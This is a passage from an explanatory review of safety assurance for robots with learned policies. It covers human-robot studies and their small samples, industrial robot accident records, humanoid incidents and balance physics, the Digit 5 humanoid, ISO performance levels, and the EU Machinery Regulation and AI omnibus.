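Whether people can predict the robot's path may matter as much as how close it comes. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, developed devices that let workers feel where the robot plans to go. They argue that a worker who doesn't know the plan may become anxious when the robot changes its path and approaches. If so, path-consistent braking could have a second advantage over swerving, because the arm stays on the path the person has already seen it take. But an arm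 that repeatedly stops and starts could also be unsettling. Römer and colleagues compared the two kinds of filter by task success, violations and duration, not by how people felt about them, and Mulkana and colleagues leave participants' opinions to future work.

Liu and colleagues tested their version of ATACOM, which leaves the policy only safe actions to choose from, on a TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms. The robot delivered a cup while a person, told to ignore the robot, looked at a phone and reached for an orange. This is a stricter test than one in which the volunteer watches the robot and makes room for it. In 25 trials with varied movements, there were no collisions, and the arm kept a minimum distance of about 18 cm. The cup held granulated sugar instead of water, and the robot delivered it without a spill in 96% of trials.

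Liu and colleagues say that their method needs practically perfect perception, and they used motion capture to get the person's position. They also acknowledge that real people would probably try to avoid the robot to some extent. That could make a collision less likely, or more likely if the person and the robot move to the same side.

### Few people, warned in advance

Twenty-five trials without a collision show only that the collision rate is below 11%, with 95% confidence. For ContactRL's 360 handovers, the rule of three gives a limit below 1%, but it assumes that the handovers are independent. They came from only twelve people, and one person's handovers tend to resemble each other. For a reaction that varies between people, such as snatching a hand away when metal touches it, the sample size is twelve. Even if none of the twelve reacted that way, as many as 22% of all people might.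 To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would, a study would need 299 participants, none of whom did.

The volunteers were also unlike many of the people who will meet these robots. In the startle study, 21 of the 29 participants were men, and the average age was 34. After the first approach, they all knew the arm would come close again. ContactRL recruited healthy adults and warned them to be careful. A feeding robot is meant for people who cannot easily feed themselves, and some of them cannot pull their head back from a fork. An injury limit meant for people who can recoil is not suitable for them, even if the robot stays within it.

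Testing at low speeds leaves the most dangerous conditions untested. Volunteers can help show that a robot touches people gently when everything works, but no ethics committee would let researchers disable a camera and send the arm at someone's hand at full speed. Researchers can use force gauges and dummies instead to see what the robot does when its safeguards fail, but these tests cannot show whether a person would notice in time and get out of the way.

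A short study also cannot show how people behave once they are used to the robot. Kirschner and colleagues gave their participants some hands-on practice between the two rounds, but this is much less exposure than a year of working beside the robot. A worker who has seen the arm stop many times may reach across its path to save a few seconds, relying entirely on the robot to stop again.

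## Records of robots in use

Accident records cover years of ordinary work, unlike short studies with volunteers. But most of the robots in them repeat a fixed program, so the records contain far more evidence about gates, sensors and repairs than about learned policies.

### Deaths and injuries near industrial robots

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics keeps a census of fatal injuries at work, but its coding system has no category for robots. For *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) therefore searched the written descriptions of deaths for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", and checked each result by hand. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, the robot hit the person while moving under its own power.

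At least 24 of the 41 people died while somebody was maintaining the robot. The type of maintenance was recorded for 17 of these deaths, and in 12 of those 17 it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These are minimum figures, because many early descriptions were short. The share of deaths known to have happened during maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second, but this may only be because the descriptions improved.

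Two larger collections cover injuries that people mostly survived. Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, found 77 accidents in the severe injury reports that OSHA collects from employers. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work.

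| Source | Cases | Period | Stationary robot | Mobile robot | Cell or cage recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | 41 deaths | 1992–2017 | 34 | 7 | 10 |
| Sanders and colleagues | 77 severe accidents | 2015–2022 | 54 | 23 | – |
| Suresh and colleagues | 1,076 claims | 2001–2020 | 937 | 64 | 150 |

In Ohio, 336 claims involved a robot without a cage, and the researchers could not tell whether the other 590 did. The last column therefore does not show that most accidents happen outside cells.

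The injuries in each collection depend partly on what people have to report. Finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso are the main injuries in the OSHA cases with stationary robots, and employers must report every amputation to OSHA. In Ohio, where a cut that needs stitches can lead to a claim, open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses, and there were fewer than five amputations. Sanders and colleagues conclude that robots need guards and collision avoidance that can detect individual hands and feet. A camera network that detects a person's torso but misses a finger near the gripper would not prevent the injury they saw most often.

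Suresh and colleagues classify three quarters of the Ohio claims as collaborative, but this is not evidence that force-limited arms injure people. Their category covers applications such as assembly, material handling and welding, and the claims go back to 2001, over a decade before the earliest standard for collaborative arms that they mention.

They also report that claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and suggest that safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but they had no reliable count of employees to calculate a rate, so part of the fall could be because fewer insured people worked near robots. Deaths in Layne's study stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. Over a similar period, annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore probably fallen, although nobody can calculate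 by how much from these data.

### Accidents inside guarded cells

A typical robot cell is a fenced area with a gate. A hard constraint stops the robot when somebody opens the gate or walks through a light curtain. People still die in cells that have this constraint.

On 29 March 2018, a 63-year-old worker entered a cell with three robots to adjust a sensor. According to the OSHA record summarized in The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, the worker then told the operator to restart the equipment to confirm that the problem was fixed. The robots completed two cycles without incident. During the third, the worker entered one robot's pod. The robot, apparently following its normal cycle, came down, struck the worker's head and pushed it onto a jig, a fixture that holds parts in place. A probe on the jig caused a fatal wound.

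SAFTENG's *Relied on Robot Cage Door Interlock* describes a similar accident in December 2024. Sensors at the entrance stopped the robot when an 18-year-old worker went in to clean a sensor. A co-worker who did not know he was inside then reset the machine from the control panel, and the robot killed him. Michigan State University describes a worker who entered a cell without putting his own lock on the gate key. Colleagues found him behind a closed gate with the robot in automatic mode. In another Michigan State University summary, a faulty safeguard let a worker open the gate while the robot stayed in automatic mode, and the arm moved when he handled a sensor connector.

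In the 2024 case, the entrance sensors worked, but they only detected people going in, and the reset cleared the only sign that the man was inside. The usual protection is lockout, in which each person cuts the power and secures the switch with a personal padlock before entering, so that nobody else can restart the robot. Layne recommends a complete power shutdown and lockout for all non-routine work. The padlock is a hard constraint once it is on, but people have to fit it every time, even for a job that takes a minute.

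A safety layer that tracks people continuously, like Thumm and Althoff's shield, could in principle prevent such accidents. However, three of these four workers had gone in to clean or adjust a sensor. If a safety layer depends on cameras, somebody has to clean and adjust those too, possibly within reach of the arm and while the layer can't track people reliably.

These accidents therefore provide evidence mainly about safeguarding, and very little about how learned policies behave. The one indirect connection is that filtered policies often stalled or failed their tasks in the experiments described earlier, and in a factory somebody has to go in and fix the problem. A learned robot that needs more of this help than a programmed one would more often put people in the situation where most of the workers in Layne's study died.

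### Humanoids in front of crowds

No comparable collection of cases exists for humanoids, and the best-known incidents come from videos. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) reports that a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, kicked a child in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. According to the Shanghai Daily, which NDTV cites, the child was not seriously hurt but the staff were slow to react.

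The kick was probably scripted. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) describes such events as displays of programmed moves and reports that the boy leaned in close during a spinning kick. A scripted routine is the simplest form of time-dependent policy, because the next move depends on the clock and not on who is standing there. Evidently, the robot either had no layer that stopped the routine when a child came within reach of its leg, or that layer failed. A learned controller may have kept the robot balanced during the kick, but neither report identifies one.

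Lim puts the force of a G1's kick at about 100 N, which is less than the 140 N that ISO/TS 15066 allows for lasting contact with the chest. The real force may well have been higher. Assuming an effective foot mass of 3 kg and the specification's values for the chest, the collision model gives 100 N at about 0.4 m/s, and a spinning kick is surely faster. A child's belly is softer than an adult's chest, which lowers the peak force, but it has no ribs to protect the organs.

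Other incidents also involved robots performing close to people. Lim mentions a G1 that injured a child in March when it swung its arm during a dance routine at a festival in Shanxi. NDTV describes a robot at a school sports day that tripped, fell and threw kicks while the performers around it backed away. A routine that follows a clock and does not check whether the robot is still standing would probably behave this way, but NDTV does not describe the controller. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint mentions a humanoid that danced uncontrollably at a restaurant, but does not specify whether a person, a script or a learned policy was controlling it.

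According to the same report, makers of humanoids know of no one their robots have seriously hurt or killed. This is consistent with the incidents above, where the known injuries seem to have been minor. But it is weak evidence, because the makers have an interest in their robots appearing safe, they may not hear about every accident, and few humanoids have so far worked within reach of people.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

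The proofs for safety layers usually end with the robot at rest, and a simple model shows why that is hard to guarantee on two legs. Treat the robot as a single mass at height h above the ground, supported at a point p under its foot. Its horizontal position x then obeys

ẍ = (g/h)(x − p)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². If the mass is slightly ahead of the support, it accelerates forward, which increases the gap and therefore the acceleration. With h = 1 m, the gap soon doubles every 0.22 seconds.

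To stop, the robot has to place its support ahead of its mass by exactly the right distance:

p = x + ẋ/√(g/h)

At a walking speed of 1 m/s, this distance is 32 cm, so the robot can't stop without putting a foot there. If a child is kneeling on that spot, the robot has to step on the child, step somewhere else and keep moving, or fall. A standing robot whose feet extend 10 cm ahead of its centre of mass can absorb a push that sets it moving at up to 0.31 m/s, but a harder push forces it to take a step.

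Cutting the power removes all of these options. Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore told the Journal that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds, or 90 kg. An 80 kg robot whose centre of mass is a metre up would release about 785 joules in a fall, nearly 500 times the 1.6 joules that the chest absorbed at the force limit in the earlier example. Only part of that energy would go into a person underneath, but even 1% would be several times the 1.6 joules absorbed at the limit.

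The case for the Simplex architecture is weaker for two-legged robots than for arms. An arm's backup controller only has to hold the arm still, but a two-legged robot's backup has to balance, avoid stepping on people and sometimes recover from a stumble, so it is much harder to analyse. It also depends on the same legs as the main controller, so a seized knee can make both controllers fail at once.

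Companies have tried several ways to work around the problem. Neura Robotics' founder says that its 80 kg humanoid, 4NE1, tries to recover its balance and, if that fails, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. This should protect someone two metres away, though not someone kneeling at its feet. Dexmate uses a wheeled base instead of legs, and keeps the centre of mass low by putting the battery and electronics there. On a level warehouse floor, such a robot can brake and stay upright without power, but the Dexmate co-founder's claim that it will not fall is too strong for any wheeled machine on a ramp or at the top of a staircase.

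### Digit 5

Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a two-legged robot for warehouses and factories, in September 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), earlier Digits had to operate behind physical barriers, but the company designed the new model to work near people without barriers. Lights and sounds warn people when the robot is about to move.

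According to TecnoAndroid, when the robot detects someone further away, it moves aside or stands still to let them pass. If the person comes very close, it can fold its legs and sit down. Sitting is a sensible safe state because it lowers the centre of mass and leaves less energy for a fall, but the robot still has to balance while it sits down. If detecting a person and sitting down took two seconds together, somebody walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.2 m in that time, so the robot would have to start while they were still well out of reach. It may not get that much warning in a narrow aisle with people coming round corners.

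These descriptions come from the company. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, points to a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops down as a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can make this movement, but not how often it fails to. Customers will get early access in the first half of 2027, so Digit 5 has no record in ordinary commercial use so far.

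The safety controller matters most for assurance, but it is the part with the least public information. Agility says that software-based safety controls drive the robot's response in real time. Pras Velagapudi, its chief technology officer, says only that the sensors are of several vision-based types. He describes the onboard Nvidia computer as central to the product's computing and part of the safety case that Agility is still building. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Until Agility finishes the safety case and someone independent examines it, the robot's safety near people is a design aim.

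It is also unclear how separate the safety controller is from the rest of the robot. Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Journal that a humanoid's "safety brain" and "functional brain" need to communicate often, and that Nvidia built its software to run the two together. This communication lets the robot respond more precisely than it could with an emergency stop, for example by stepping aside while carrying a box. But it creates more ways for a fault in one to affect the other, and a proof about the safety controller would have to rule those out.

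### What 65,000 hours can show

Agility reports that its robots have worked more than 65,000 hours for customers. If none of those hours included a serious injury, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of 3/65,000, or 4.6 serious injuries per 100,000 hours.

That bound is high for a large fleet. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, talks about putting 150 robots into one warehouse. TecnoAndroid reports that Digit 5's fast-charging battery could let each robot work 20 hours a day, which would total about 1.1 million hours a year for the fleet. At the upper bound, that would mean about 50 serious injuries a year. The true rate is very probably far lower, but 65,000 hours are too few to establish that. The same fleet would have to run for almost three years without a serious injury to bring the bound down to one per million hours.

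The hours also come from earlier Digits that worked behind barriers, where a robot could usually fall or swing an arm without anyone nearby. If people were within reach for 1% of the time, only 650 hours would count towards the risk to them, and the bound would rise to one serious injury per 217 hours. Digit 5 also has new legs and sensors, and will do different jobs. The old hours are useful evidence that Agility can keep humanoids running in real warehouses, but very little evidence about what happens when somebody walks up to one.

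### Gaps in the records

Accident records are of little help in comparing learned and programmed robots. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the word "robot" give a date, an industry code, a short description and whether somebody died. One list of 20 cases contains nine deaths, including one from natural causes, so a reader must first pick out the relevant accidents. OSHA's *Accident Report Detail* for a death in 1994 adds the person's age, sex and occupation, and a paragraph about the accident. A reader can infer from that paragraph that the man was holding the robot's controls and apparently set it off himself while bending over a wheel. But the form has no field for the type of controller, so the type is recorded only if someone happens to mention it in the description.

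Suresh and colleagues suggest recording the robot's model number. This would not be enough for robots that use learned policies, because the same G1 can perform a script in the morning and run a learned policy in the afternoon. An investigator would also need to know the software version, the command the policy proposed, and whether a safety filter changed it.

The records also lack exposure data. NIOSH, the US institute for research on safety at work, told Claims Journal (2019) that the lack of standard codes for robot injuries makes it hard to establish how often they happen. Better codes would improve the count of injuries, but calculating a rate also requires the number of hours people spent near robots, which employers have little reason to measure. Workplace databases also leave out anyone who isn't at work, such as a boy watching a show.

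Near misses go largely unrecorded because compensation claims and severe injury reports require an injury. In the sorting experiment by Römer and colleagues, the unfiltered arm often broke its safety limits near a person, but an accident database would not record this. Falls behind a barrier are also near misses. If Agility's 65,000 hours had included 100 falls, for instance, the company could estimate the fall rate to within about 20%, and then work out how often a falling robot would hit somebody without the barriers.

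## What standards and law accept as assurance

Before a new robot goes on sale, accident records can't show that it is safe, so assessors rely mainly on evidence about its design. For each way the robot could injure someone, they ask which part prevents the injury and how often that part fails. A robot with a learned policy can pass even if nobody understands the policy, as long as something else prevents the injuries.

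### Safety functions and performance levels

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), defines a safety function as a function that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping a robot arm when someone walks through a light curtain is a safety function, but picking up a cup is not, even though a robot that does it badly may hurt someone.

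ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously, meaning they would not work when needed.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 330,000 hours |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 330,000 to 1 million hours |
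| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 10 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 million hours |

Level d is the usual level for industrial robots. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made it the default, together with a structure in which no single fault disables the safety function. The current edition, from 2025, sets out the requirements for individual safety functions in more detail.

Showing such low rates by testing would take far too long, so engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose two separate circuits monitor the arm's speed, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, and the arm stops whenever they disagree. A fault in one circuit then only stops the arm. The main danger is a cause that disables both at once, such as a power surge. If 2% of dangerous failures have such a cause, the monitoring function fails dangerously 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per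 hour, which is within level d.

This calculation works for relays and chips because they fail at random and manufacturers know roughly how often. Ordinary software does not wear out, so the standard instead prescribes how engineers specify, write, review and test it.

### One arm, step by step

A vision-language-action model on an ordinary computer might control an arm that sorts parts at a bench. The usual way to certify such an arm is to add a small safety controller with its own sensors and its own connection to the brakes.

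1. The learned policy proposes a movement, for example towards a part at 1.2 m/s.
2. The safety controller measures the speed of the joints through two circuits. While somebody may be within reach, it allows at most 0.13 m/s, the cap calculated earlier for a hand pinned to the bench.
3. A laser scanner detects anyone who enters the area around the bench. It doesn't recognise people, so it reacts to a trolley in the same way.
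4. If the arm exceeds the speed limit, or someone comes too close for its current speed, the safety controller triggers a protective stop. The brakes close, and the arm can continue once the area is clear.

An ordinary program normally scales the policy's commands down to stay below the limit, so the safety controller has to act only if that program fails.

The failure rate of a safety function is the sum of the failure rates of its parts. If the scanner fails dangerously 2 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, the controller 1 × 10⁻⁷ and the brakes 2 × 10⁻⁷, the function fails dangerously 5 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in two million hours. The sum does not include the policy. The assessor assumes that the policy may propose any movement at any time, then disconnects sensors, commands excessive speeds and measures how far the arm travels before it stops.

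This is why the policy can remain uncertified. Its developers can retrain it every week without changing the certified function, so they don't have to collect millions of failure-free hours again for each version. The policy would need the same safety controller whether it was trained under a cost budget or with no regard for safety.

But the certificate covers only the hazards that the safety function controls. If the retrained policy starts picking up screwdrivers, a speed limit set for a blunt gripper is no longer suitable. ISO 10218-2 therefore requires a risk assessment of the whole application. An engineer can hardly list the workpieces for an arm that follows spoken instructions, as they could for one that sorts four kinds of part.

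### A neural network in the safety function

The scanner makes the arm slow down or stop for trolleys, and it may not detect a hand reaching over the bench above its beam. A camera with a neural network can tell a person from a trolley and locate their hands, so the arm can work faster and closer to people. However, if the protective stop depends on the network, the safety function includes a learned component.

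The calculation for the two speed circuits does not apply to a network that detects people, because such a network does not fail at random with age. It misses a person because of their pose, clothing or lighting, and it will miss them again under the same conditions. A second copy of the network does not help, because it makes the same mistake. Bricher and Müller found misses in certain poses, which better wiring would not have prevented.

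Suppose people approach the arm ten times an hour and the network misses one approach in 10,000. If every miss counts as a dangerous failure, the rate is 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the upper limit for level d. To meet the limit, the network must miss fewer than one approach in ten million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million approaches without a miss, and they would have to represent the people and conditions the robot will meet.

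Designers can avoid the problem by having the scanner control the stop and using the network only to slow the arm earlier or steer it away from people. The robot then stops less often, and a mistake by the network can't disable the protection. But the arm still can't work closer to people than the scanner allows, and working closer was the main reason for adding the camera.

The older standards offer little help with networks that have a safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults above its lowest safety level. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, is more useful because it sorts uses of AI by role. The network that decides when to stop the arm belongs in the most demanding group. A policy outside the safety function that can still affect it, for example by triggering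 more stops, belongs in a less demanding group, and AI that the designer has separated well enough to have no effect on safety belongs in the least demanding one.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can fully cover the first, such as a small model that engineers can inspect. They can't fully cover the second, but developers can still identify the properties it needs and find methods to check them. For the third, no such methods exist yet. A network that detects people would probably fall in the second class, if its developers can show enough about its data, accuracy and behaviour in unfamiliar conditions.

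TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this work into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), manufacturers must base their risk assessments on existing technical standards until standards for AI in machinery are available. The firm adds that, to limit their liability, manufacturers must also consider the current state of science and technology.

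### Assurance cases for learned components

Developers cannot calculate a failure rate for the network, but they can argue for its safety in an assurance case, such as the safety case Agility is building for Digit 5.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the safety argument for a learned component into six stages. For the bench camera, developers would first define what the network contributes to the robot's safety, then turn that into requirements, such as detecting a hand anywhere within two metres in under 200 ms. The next three stages cover data, training and verification. Developers would have to show, for example, that the data include gloves, crouching people and bodies half hidden by a cupboard, and that the verification used images the network had not been trained on. The last stage covers how the network performs once it is part of the robot.

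An assurance case makes gaps in the evidence easier to find. A reviewer who sees that the data contains no photographs of children can reject the claim that the network detects children, even if its average accuracy is excellent. But an assurance case does not produce a performance level, and two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. Its strength still depends largely on testing, which has the same sample-size limits as before.

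### Standards for service robots and robots that balance

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers robots in shops, homes and other service settings. The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014. By June 2026, its revision had reached the final draft stage, the last before publication. The revision, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers personal and commercial use, sets requirements for physical contact with people, and adds information on functional safety.

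Standards for robots that balance are further behind. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026, with publication expected by mid-2028. It applies to machines that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and wheeled balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public. A separate second part is planned on integrating these robots into applications.

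The draft would therefore cover a humanoid in a warehouse, but not one that performs for a crowd or helps in a kitchen. ISO refers users in non-industrial settings to other standards, such as ISO 13482, so the humanoids closest to children will not have a standard written for balancing robots. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that the use of safety standards in research lags behind the technology.

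### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation imposes legal duties on anyone who sells a robot there. There is no transitional period, according to *The new European Machinery Regulation* from Germany's institute for occupational safety (BAuA), so the old directive governs machines sold before that date.

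The regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks in a fixed order. They must first eliminate hazards through design, then add protective measures for the hazards that remain, and then warn users about what is left. A lighter arm comes under the first step and a protective stop under the second. Training a policy to be careful fits neither step neatly, since the hazard remains and nothing enforces the protection.

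Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves. If they follow a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the machine is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For machines and components listed in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, manufacturers must involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products. Part A includes both safety components and systems built into machinery that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions".

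A learned policy outside the safety function does not meet this description. If the bench arm relies on its scanner, no notified body has to examine its vision-language-action model. Even when a robot contains a learning system that Part A covers, the notified body assesses that system but not the complete machine, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026).

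Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, explains that the law also requires a robot that keeps learning to stay within a predefined "task and movement space", and that people must be able to correct it. Engineers can enforce the movement space with a hard constraint, but Mahler points out that the task is harder to fix in advance because users often decide what the robot does and where.

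The robot must also be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. This would fill part of the gap in today's accident records. However, manufacturers only have to disclose the data when an authority makes a justified request, and only to show that the machine complies. A record of the safety function's decisions also may not include the policy's decisions.

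### Frozen after training

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Whether the term includes networks that are frozen after training matters a great deal, because most networks stop changing before installation.

Intertek (2025) argues that the stricter rules apply to behaviour that came from learning, whether or not the learning continues, so even a frozen policy from reinforcement learning would count if it had a safety function. Intertek sells assurance for AI systems and benefits if more of them need testing, but its argument has merit. Mahler reports that the regulation's reasons for its stricter rules are data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and a frozen network depends on its data and is as opaque as one that is still learning. Very few safety systems keep learning in use, so limiting the category to those that do would leave it almost empty.

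The wording favours the narrower reading. If every trained network were self-evolving, the phrase "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the machine's "intended evolution" during its lifecycle, which suggests changes after the sale. Mahler treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning, and worries that a robot could learn to do things its original risk assessment did not cover. On this reading, a frozen network is not self-evolving, even if it behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

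The consequences for a network that detects people depend on how the manufacturer sells it.

| Frozen network that detects people | If the term includes it | If the term excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | Notified body required | Notified body required unless harmonised standards cover all relevant requirements |
| Built into the robot | Notified body required for that system | Manufacturer can assess it alone |

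The answer currently makes little difference for a separate device that detects people. Such devices are in Part B of Annex I, so manufacturers can avoid a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) record participants' concerns that existing standards only partly cover the requirements on AI. But for a network inside a robot arm, the answer determines whether anyone independent has to examine it.

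The Commission is preparing a guide to the regulation. In November 2025, the editorial group's subgroup on AI safety functions and software had 41 listed members and planned three drafting teams (*Machinery Regulation Editorial Group*, 2025). A year later, the Commission had released four chapters of the guide, on the security and safety of control systems, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines. The editorial group had not fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026. The guide will not be binding, so a court could read the regulation differently.

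A cautious manufacturer can involve a notified body now rather than risk guessing wrong. One that can't afford this can keep learning out of the safety function, as many designs probably will because of the uncertainty.

### What the AI omnibus changed

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have imposed its own duties on some of the same robots. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI omnibus, moved machinery out of the part of the Act where those duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements will cover matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

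Robots will therefore come under the Machinery Regulation from January 2027 without the new requirements, which may arrive more than 18 months later. Other products with built-in high-risk AI also have until August 2028, so machinery has not received a longer delay.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes the change as a late and long-disputed amendment. The official justification is that the two laws overlapped. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal*, from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the change pushes AI in machinery towards sectoral rules and away from the Act's general ones. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* reports that machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the Act's framework, though it remains tied to the Act. Whether people near robots lose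 any protection depends on how closely the Commission's new requirements follow the old ones.

The AI Act's classification of high-risk systems still determines which robots the new requirements will cover. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires a third-party assessment. The omnibus keeps a broad definition of "safety component", which includes any component whose failure endangers people, even if it has no safety purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written before the omnibus, software that makes a gas boiler more efficient is a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

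By the same reasoning, a learned policy could be a safety component if its training is the only thing stopping the arm from crushing a hand. If the robot also has an independent certified stop, a fault in the policy is much less likely to endanger anyone, so the designer has a good argument that the policy isn't a safety component.

### Evidence for each design

A stability proof can support the claim that an arm controlled by a policy of restricted form will not drift off or oscillate. An assessor would also need evidence that the trained network meets the theorem's conditions and that the software on the robot matches the mathematics. Even then, stability does not limit the arm's speed or force or keep it away from people, so the robot still needs a separate safety function.

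A safety filter comes closest to meeting the standards because it can be a separate safety function. Its proof shows that the method works if certain assumptions hold, so the assessor needs evidence for those assumptions. For Thumm and Althoff's reachability shield, this would include measured stopping times and evidence that the assumed maximum human speed suits the site and that the sensor locates every part of the body reliably enough for performance level d. The code would also need a suitable development process, and the computer a suitable failure rate. Even with sound mathematics, a barrier function that depends on a vision-language model to identify the obstacle would have difficulty meeting the sensor requirement.

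A manufacturer that relies on soft training alone to prevent injuries gives the policy a safety function, and has to justify an enormous network to the standard described above. If the manufacturer doesn't treat the learned caution as a safety function, the risk assessment contains a serious hazard that nothing reliably reduces. Test results for a trained policy can still show that the robot will rarely trigger its protective stop. They may also be the main evidence available, along with restrictions on what the robot may handle, for hazards that no certified function addresses, such as handing someone a hot pan.

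### Robots that can't simply stop

Certified stops suit an arm bolted to a bench much better than a mobile, general-purpose robot. The arm has a known reach and a short list of tasks, and is usually safe at rest. A two-legged robot has to keep its balance while it stops, so its protective function must do far more than limit speed and apply a brake. If that function relies on a neural network to distinguish clear floor from a child's hand, the part that needs certification once again depends on learned behaviour.

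Some hazards also remain when a general-purpose robot stops. A robot that halts halfway through cooking may leave a pan on the heat, and one that halts while helping somebody out of a chair may drop them. Designers can define other safe states, such as sitting down or lowering a load, but the robot has to recognise which one suits the situation.

Mahler explains that the Machinery Regulation lets autonomous mobile machines either stay within a specified zone or detect obstacles, and requires that a human supervisor be able to stop them or move them to a safe state. For now, the easiest way to get a general-purpose robot through an assessment is probably to limit it to a wheeled base, a marked area of floor and a list of objects it may carry.
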